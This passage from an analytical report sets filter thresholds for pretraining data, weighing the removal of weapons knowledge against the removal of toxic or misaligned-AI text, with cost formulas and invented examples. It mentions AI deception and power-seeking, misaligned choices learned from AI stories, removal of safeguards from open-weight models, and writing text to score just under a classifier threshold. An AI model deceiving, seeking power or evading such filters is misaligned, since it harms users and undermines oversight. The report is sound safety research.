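| Stories about treacherous AI | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1,000,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Abusive forum posts | 50% | 100% | 10,000 | 5,000 | None |

A developer who wants to minimize average harm would rank missing the abusive posts as worst, because they do moderate damage half the time, and missing the virology papers as second worst. That order could easily change. If safety training later removes nine-tenths of the abuse, the average harm from the posts falls to 500 and the virology papers rank first. The papers also rank first if their chance of leading to harm is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, and nobody can estimate such a small probability to within a factor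 of ten.

For a developer who cares most about the worst case, the virology papers matter most and the stories second, while the abusive posts hardly matter. Better safety training against abuse would not change this order. A developer about to give agents control of important systems might put the stories first, since they would rank above the papers if the chance of disaster from the stories were more than ten times higher.

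Worst-case reasoning still has to account for probability. A developer who looked only at the size of the worst outcome would have to treat the virology papers and the AI stories as equally bad. They could also justify removing almost any scientific text, because nearly all of it might contribute to a weapon.

Whether average or worst-case harm is the better measure depends partly on whether the developer can correct a miss after release. In the post for METR, the trial's senior author argues that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the safeguards on a closed model. The argument fails if the company can't withdraw the model or the stakes are too high. Average harm is a reasonable measure for abusive replies, because they produce complaints that the developer of a closed model can act on. A pandemic or a destructive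 agent might give no such warning, which is a reason to judge weapons knowledge and serious misalignment by their worst cases, especially in a model whose weights anyone can download.

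## Whether the two filters should run at different thresholds

An obvious proposal is to run filters for hazardous knowledge at high recall, putting up with the good text they remove, and to run filters for harmful dispositions at high precision, so that they remove only the worst. None of the experiments described so far trained a model with both. The proposal rests on five premises:

1. A missed document about weapons does more harm than a missed document that encourages bad behaviour.
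2. Developers can correct less of that harm later.
3. Good text that a knowledge filter removes is easier to put back.
4. Removing more toxic or misaligned text gains little, or makes the model worse.
5. Developers can get the recall or precision they aim for.

The claim about severity holds if the bad behaviour is abuse. It is doubtful for deception or power-seeking, which could do damage on the same scale as a weapon. It fails for weapons text that attackers can easily find and understand without the model.

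The argument about what can be corrected after pretraining supports the proposal most clearly for open-weight models, where training on Wikipedia articles restored knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden. In a closed model, the developer can block biology questions with a classifier but has no reliable way to detect deception.

Developers can easily restore harmless biology that the filter removed, but restoring text that is both useful and dangerous also helps attackers. We have little comparable evidence for dispositions, because nobody seems to have retrained a toxicity-filtered model on the text its filter removed.

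The results on toxic text somewhat support the idea that removing a lot of text gains little, but Tice and colleagues provide the best evidence against it. Their filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, so it had high recall and low precision. It substantially reduced misaligned choices with little visible damage, although adding good examples worked better. By comparison, Longpre and colleagues' most lenient filter barely reduced toxic output.

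The premise about recall and precision is doubtful for both knowledge and dispositions. Developers can't easily count what a knowledge filter misses. A disposition filter meant to remove the worst documents in practice removes the ones with the highest scores, and Paulo and colleagues found that the examples a classifier rated most harmful were not the ones that did the most damage. A high-precision filter might therefore remove the most offensive text but miss the text that most influences the model.

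The premises therefore hold up best when weapons knowledge in an open-weight model is compared with toxic speech.

### Adding correction and restoration to the rule

The basic threshold rule compares the cost of a miss, M, with the cost of an over-removal, O. Suppose the developer later corrects a share c of the harm from misses and restores a share s of what over-removals cost, after allowing for the expense of the repairs. The costs that remain are M(1 − c) and O(1 − s), and the threshold becomes

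O(1 − s) ÷ [M(1 − c) + O(1 − s)].

The following figures are invented. For hazardous knowledge, a miss does 100 units of harm and the developer corrects 10% of it, leaving 90. An over-removal does 1 unit of harm and the developer reverses half, leaving 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 ÷ 90.5, or about 0.006. For dispositions, a miss does 5 units of harm and post-training corrects 80%, leaving 1. An over-removal does 1 unit of harm, but the developer reverses only 20%, leaving 0.8. The threshold is 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44.

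In the invented corpus of 1,000 documents from the first section, a threshold of 0.006 removes 220 documents, including 48 of the 50 harmful ones. A threshold of 0.44 removes 40, including 30 harmful ones. These figures illustrate the proposal, but other inputs give very different results.

| Invented case | Cost of a miss | Share corrected | Cost of an over-removal | Share restored | Threshold |
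|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | 100 | 10% | 1 | 50% | 0.006 |
| The same, closed model with good classifiers | 100 | 95% | 1 | 50% | 0.09 |
| The same, but attackers can easily get the text elsewhere | 2 | 10% | 1 | 50% | 0.22 |
| Harmful dispositions | 5 | 80% | 1 | 20% | 0.44 |
| The same, but removed text is scarce dialect | 5 | 80% | 10 | 20% | 0.89 |
| Severe misalignment that post-training barely reaches | 500 | 10% | 1 | 20% | 0.002 |

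In the last row the order reverses, and the filter for misalignment should be stricter than the one for weapons. Poor correction in post-training isn't enough to cause this. If the harm from a miss is 5 and none of it is corrected, the threshold for dispositions falls only to 0.14. It would reach the threshold for weapons knowledge only if the harm were about 160 with 10% corrected, or 720 with 80% corrected. The reversal therefore depends mainly on how bad the misalignment could be and how likely the missed text is to cause it, which are the two things developers know least about.

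In the original two cases, the filters should run at different thresholds even if the estimates are fairly far off. After repairs, a miss is 180 times as bad as an over-removal for knowledge and 1.25 times as bad for dispositions, a 144-fold difference. If the first ratio were twelve times too high and the second twelve times too low, both filters should run at the same threshold, about 0.06. Errors of that size are possible for disasters that have never happened, but they would have to go in opposite directions.

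### When removal does more harm than good

The rule assumes that removing a truly harmful document always helps. For toxic text this may be false, because the model may learn from the document what abuse looks like. Let L be the value of that lesson, and let M and O now stand for the costs left after repairs. Removal is the better choice when

p × (M − L) > (1 − p) × O.

If the lesson is worth more than the harm, the left side is at most zero and the right side is at least zero, so the developer should keep the document however certain the classifier is that it is toxic.

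In such cases, the threshold formula gives values outside the range of a probability. With M at 1, O at 0.8 and L at 1.5, it gives 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. With L at 2, it gives −4, and a developer who applied the formula as written would delete the whole corpus, since every score is above −4. The correct decision is still to remove nothing, because dividing both sides of the inequality by a negative number reverses it.

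The benefit of training on toxic text also depends on the amount. Li and colleagues got the best results after steering when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and worse results with more. A developer who believed this would want to keep a certain amount of toxic text, but a threshold is a poor way to select it because it keeps borderline documents and removes the clearest examples, which may teach the model the most. The developer could avoid this by keeping a random sample of the flagged documents, or by tagging them and keeping them all.

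Filtering hazardous knowledge may have some of the same problem. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) put a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during further pretraining instead of deleting them, and found that models refused more precisely when they retained more of the hazardous subject. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse health questions, but they only had to distinguish medicine from everything else, not dangerous questions from harmless ones.

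More precise refusals are a reason to prefer marking to deletion in a closed model, where the developer controls further training. This reason is weak for an open-weight model, because marking leaves the knowledge in place and an attacker who retrains the model may well be able to extract it.

### When one miss depends on the others

The rule also fails when many documents contain the same fact. Suppose that all 50 harmful documents in the invented corpus describe one laboratory method, that a model learns the method if it is trained on five or more of them, and that the harm from learning it is 4,500. As before, each over-removal causes a loss of 0.5 after restoration.

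| Threshold | Misses | Harm from misses | Cost of over-removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4,500 | 5 | 4,505 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 4,500 | 29 | 4,529 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0 | 86 | 86 |

Catching one more of these documents usually makes no difference. A developer whose filter misses 20 and who looks only at the next document would see no reason to filter harder, so the developer has to compare whole operating points. In that comparison, the strictest filter is far better than the others, and the filter with 84% recall is the worst, because it removes more good text than a lenient one and prevents nothing.

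This weakens the case for high recall when a classifier can't recognise enough of the relevant text without unacceptable trade-offs. The developer may then do better with a lenient filter, or none, and put the effort into other safeguards.

Rathi and Radford's tests with deliberately wrong labels also suggest that partial filtering brings disproportionately little benefit, but they flipped labels in both directions, so the tests didn't isolate the effect of misses. In a real corpus, some facts appear in three documents and others in three thousand, so averaging over them would smooth out the sharp jump in the invented table.

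### Reading 0.0105 as a cost ratio

O'Brien and colleagues ran their classifier for biological weapons text at a threshold of 0.0105. Turned round, the threshold rule gives the cost ratio that would justify a threshold t:

r = (1 − t) ÷ t.

At a threshold of 0.0105, a miss would be about 94 times as bad as an over-removal. If that ratio already allowed for repairs that correct 10% of the harm from misses and restore half the loss from over-removals, the ratio before repairs would be about 52.

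These numbers only illustrate the rule. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold that removed about 5% of the midtraining documents, and deliberately did little further tuning to avoid fitting the filter too closely to their tests. By the same rule, the 0.5 threshold they used for one model would imply that a miss and an over-removal are equally bad. The team presumably didn't change its view of how bad these errors are for biological weapons from one model to the next.

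They also did not show that a score of 0.0105 means a probability of 1.05%. About 34% of the classifier's training examples were on target, compared with about 11% of the web documents that the keywords sent to it. If the scores were accurate for the training mixture, Elkan's correction would turn 0.0105 into a probability of about 0.26% on web text, and the cost ratio would rise from 94 to about 380. But the correction assumes that harmful documents look alike in the training data and on the web, and most of the training examples were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them.

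The filter is also more likely to remove long harmless documents than short ones, because it removes a document if any one passage scores above the threshold. If each passage of a harmless book independently had a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, a book of 20 passages would have an 18% chance of removal.

Developers can estimate the ratio without assuming that the scores are probabilities. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 removed about 2.6 million more midtraining documents. If experts read a random sample of those and found that one in a hundred was hazardous, the stricter setting would make sense only if a miss were at least 99 times as bad as an over-removal. If they found one in ten, a ratio of nine would be enough. Any developer could do this for two candidate thresholds with a few thousand documents and some expert time.

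### The case for one filter

A single filter is simpler to build, run and audit than two. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took little arithmetic, but it occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, compared with 15,600 for one full training run. A second filter of the same kind could double the chip-hours needed for filtering.

The invented corpus gives a rough estimate of how much worse a single threshold would do. Suppose a developer filters 1,000 of its documents for hazardous knowledge and another 1,000 for harmful dispositions, with the penalties from the main example. Separate thresholds give a total penalty of 294, compared with 406 for one strict threshold of 0.01 and 1,833 for one lenient threshold of 0.5. A developer who wants only one setting should therefore choose the strict one. It does worse than separate settings because it removes a lot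 of harmless text from the disposition half. Some developers might accept that for simplicity, but they should not if toxic text teaches the model something useful, a benefit these totals leave out.

A developer can set separate thresholds and still save computation, because one classifier can read each document once and give it one score for hazardous knowledge and another for harmful dispositions.

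Documents that carry both harms are a better argument against treating the two filters as wholly separate. Take a document with a 0.4% chance of containing hazardous knowledge and a 30% chance of encouraging bad behaviour. Both are below the thresholds of 0.006 and 0.44, so neither filter removes it. But the expected harm from keeping it is

0.004 × 90 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.66.

If the two harms are independent, the chance that the document is harmless is about 70%. Removing it then has an expected loss of between 0.35 and 0.56, depending on whether the developer can restore half of what removal takes away or only a fifth. Removal is better either way. The remedy is to add up the expected harms for each document, which requires separate scores and losses for the two harms rather than a single score for "harmful".

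Developers may also have a limit on how much text they can afford to lose in total. It might seem to follow that they should set the filters together at one level. In fact a shared limit pushes the two thresholds further apart. It works like an extra charge, λ, on every document removed by either filter, and the threshold becomes

(O + λ) ÷ (M + O),

where M and O are again the costs after repairs. With λ at 0.5, the threshold for knowledge rises from 0.006 to 0.011 and the threshold for dispositions from 0.44 to 0.72. With λ at 1, the knowledge threshold is still only 0.017, while the disposition threshold reaches 1, so that filter removes nothing. When good text is scarce, the developer should give up disposition filtering first, provided that the costs are anything like those in the example.

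Two thresholds may even be too few. Abuse and deception differ so much in severity that one threshold for all dispositions makes little sense. The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged document. It can be low for tagging but should be higher if the model trains against the document's content, as in *DETER*. *DETER* points out that the best data to train against need not be the data that a developer should remove. A developer could remove every document that scores above 0.006 and train against only those that score above 0.5.

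### Open-weight and closed models

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues for stricter limits when anyone can download a model's weights. Its limits are risk thresholds, meaning how dangerous a model may be before the developer should hold it back, rather than cut-off scores for a filter, but the same reasoning applies. A developer can accept more dangerous capability in a closed model because access controls and monitoring reduce some of the risk. Open release removes most of those controls, which in the extended rule means a lower share of harm corrected.

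They also recommend that developers estimate the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, and they cite evidence that this gap widens as models grow. Developers of an open-weight model should estimate the harm from a missed weapons document using the version without safeguards. Few attackers need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves, because one professional team can do it and publish the result.

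Under the framework, open release is a weaker reason to tighten the disposition filter than the knowledge filter. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse. But they warn that ordinary fine-tuning can erode safety training, and that users of an open model may never install a corrected version. If these problems cut the share of disposition harm that gets corrected in the main example from 80% to 50%, the threshold would fall from 0.44 to 0.24. Going from a closed model with good classifiers to an open one lowered the knowledge threshold from 0.09 to 0.006, which is a much larger change in the cost ratio.

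Whether a model's weights are open isn't enough to determine how strict its filter should be. Tse and colleagues judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of tools people already have, and recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier. A small open-weight model that contains less virology knowledge than last year's free models may not need as strict a filter as the most capable closed model.

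Releasing a model in stages can also give the developer some chance to correct for harmful material the filter missed. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. A developer who finds a gap in the filter during such a period can still delay publishing the weights, but can't easily remove what the model has learned. The benefit therefore depends on whether the developer is willing to retrain the model or keep it closed.

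### Pretraining and midtraining

A filter may need different settings at different stages of training. In O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining data, academic papers made up 23% of the tokens and general web pages only half. Hazardous methods and useful biology are both concentrated in scientific text, so missing a hazardous document and removing a harmless one probably both do more harm there than on the web. If both harms grow by the same factor, the right threshold stays the same. A higher share of hazardous documents doesn't change it either, as long as the scores are true probabilities for that stage. But a classifier calibrated on web pages will probably score hazardous documents too low in a more scientific mixture, so the developer should recalibrate it.

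O'Brien and colleagues made one of their two main filters less strict in midtraining, where the classifier kept about 3.9 million documents that keywords alone would have removed. None of the combinations they tested was clearly best, and they concluded that the choice depends on how a developer weighs removing the targeted knowledge against preserving general ability.

A developer can also reduce both kinds of error at once more affordably in midtraining. The keywords flagged about 8 million documents there, compared with about 35 million in pretraining, so a larger and more accurate classifier could check all of them for less money. A miss is also easier to correct before release. A developer that has kept a copy of the model from the end of pretraining can repeat midtraining alone, which in this case was 50 billion of 550 billion tokens, whereas correcting a miss in the pretraining data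 would mean restarting training from the beginning.

Tice and colleagues found that documents about badly behaved AIs did more harm late in training. This is a weak reason to set the disposition filter's threshold much lower in midtraining, because they added millions of such documents rather than letting a few through. Using a more accurate classifier is safer than lowering the threshold that far.

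Testing these choices would mean training a model for each setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Yet at the scale O'Brien and colleagues used, testing five thresholds for each of two filters would take about 156,000 chip-hours, or some $620,000 at $4 an hour, which a leading developer could easily afford but most academic groups could not.

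### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't tell whether companies already use separate thresholds. In a GovAI survey of frontier developers' safeguards from August 2026, Isabella Duan and colleagues counted pretraining filters and post-training as the two safeguards built into the model itself. The survey was about extreme misuse by non-state actors, such as chemical or biological attacks and cyberattacks, so it didn't cover filters meant to make a model less abusive or less deceptive.

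The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also emphasizes capabilities in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which lists data filtering with unlearning and distillation among measures that limit them. The report defines these measures as ways to keep a model from having knowledge or abilities that could enable harm. The definition doesn't include dispositions, even though filters for toxic text are older than filters for weapons knowledge.

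O'Brien and colleagues reviewed documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and found no precise account of how much text the companies had removed or how they had judged success. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how strict a company's filter is.

The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* names the kinds of content that Beam's developers filtered and says they removed duplicates to limit memorisation, but it gives no threshold, recall, precision or share of documents removed. It describes the later stages of safety work in more detail. The developers trained a separate copy of the pretrained model on safety data, then combined what it had learned with the abilities of another copy trained for general performance.

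Tse and colleagues recommend filtering as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, but they don't suggest a target recall or precision. They say research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities, which would make a common target hard to justify. A developer can still report how its own filter performed.

This matters more when a company uses its filter to defend a release. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. A filter with 98% recall would support that justification much better than one with 60% recall, and if nobody has measured the recall, it is unclear how much support the filter provides.

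Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, since a list of the removed documents would show attackers what to read. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter had removed but published the threshold, the share removed at each stage and the models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* withholds the weights, the removed data and the code for reversing the filter, but describes the training settings and tests. A company could likewise report, for each target and stage of training, the share of documents removed, the precision on a labelled sample and how it estimated recall. It might have to keep the exact classifier and threshold private, because someone who had both could write harmful text that scores just below the threshold.
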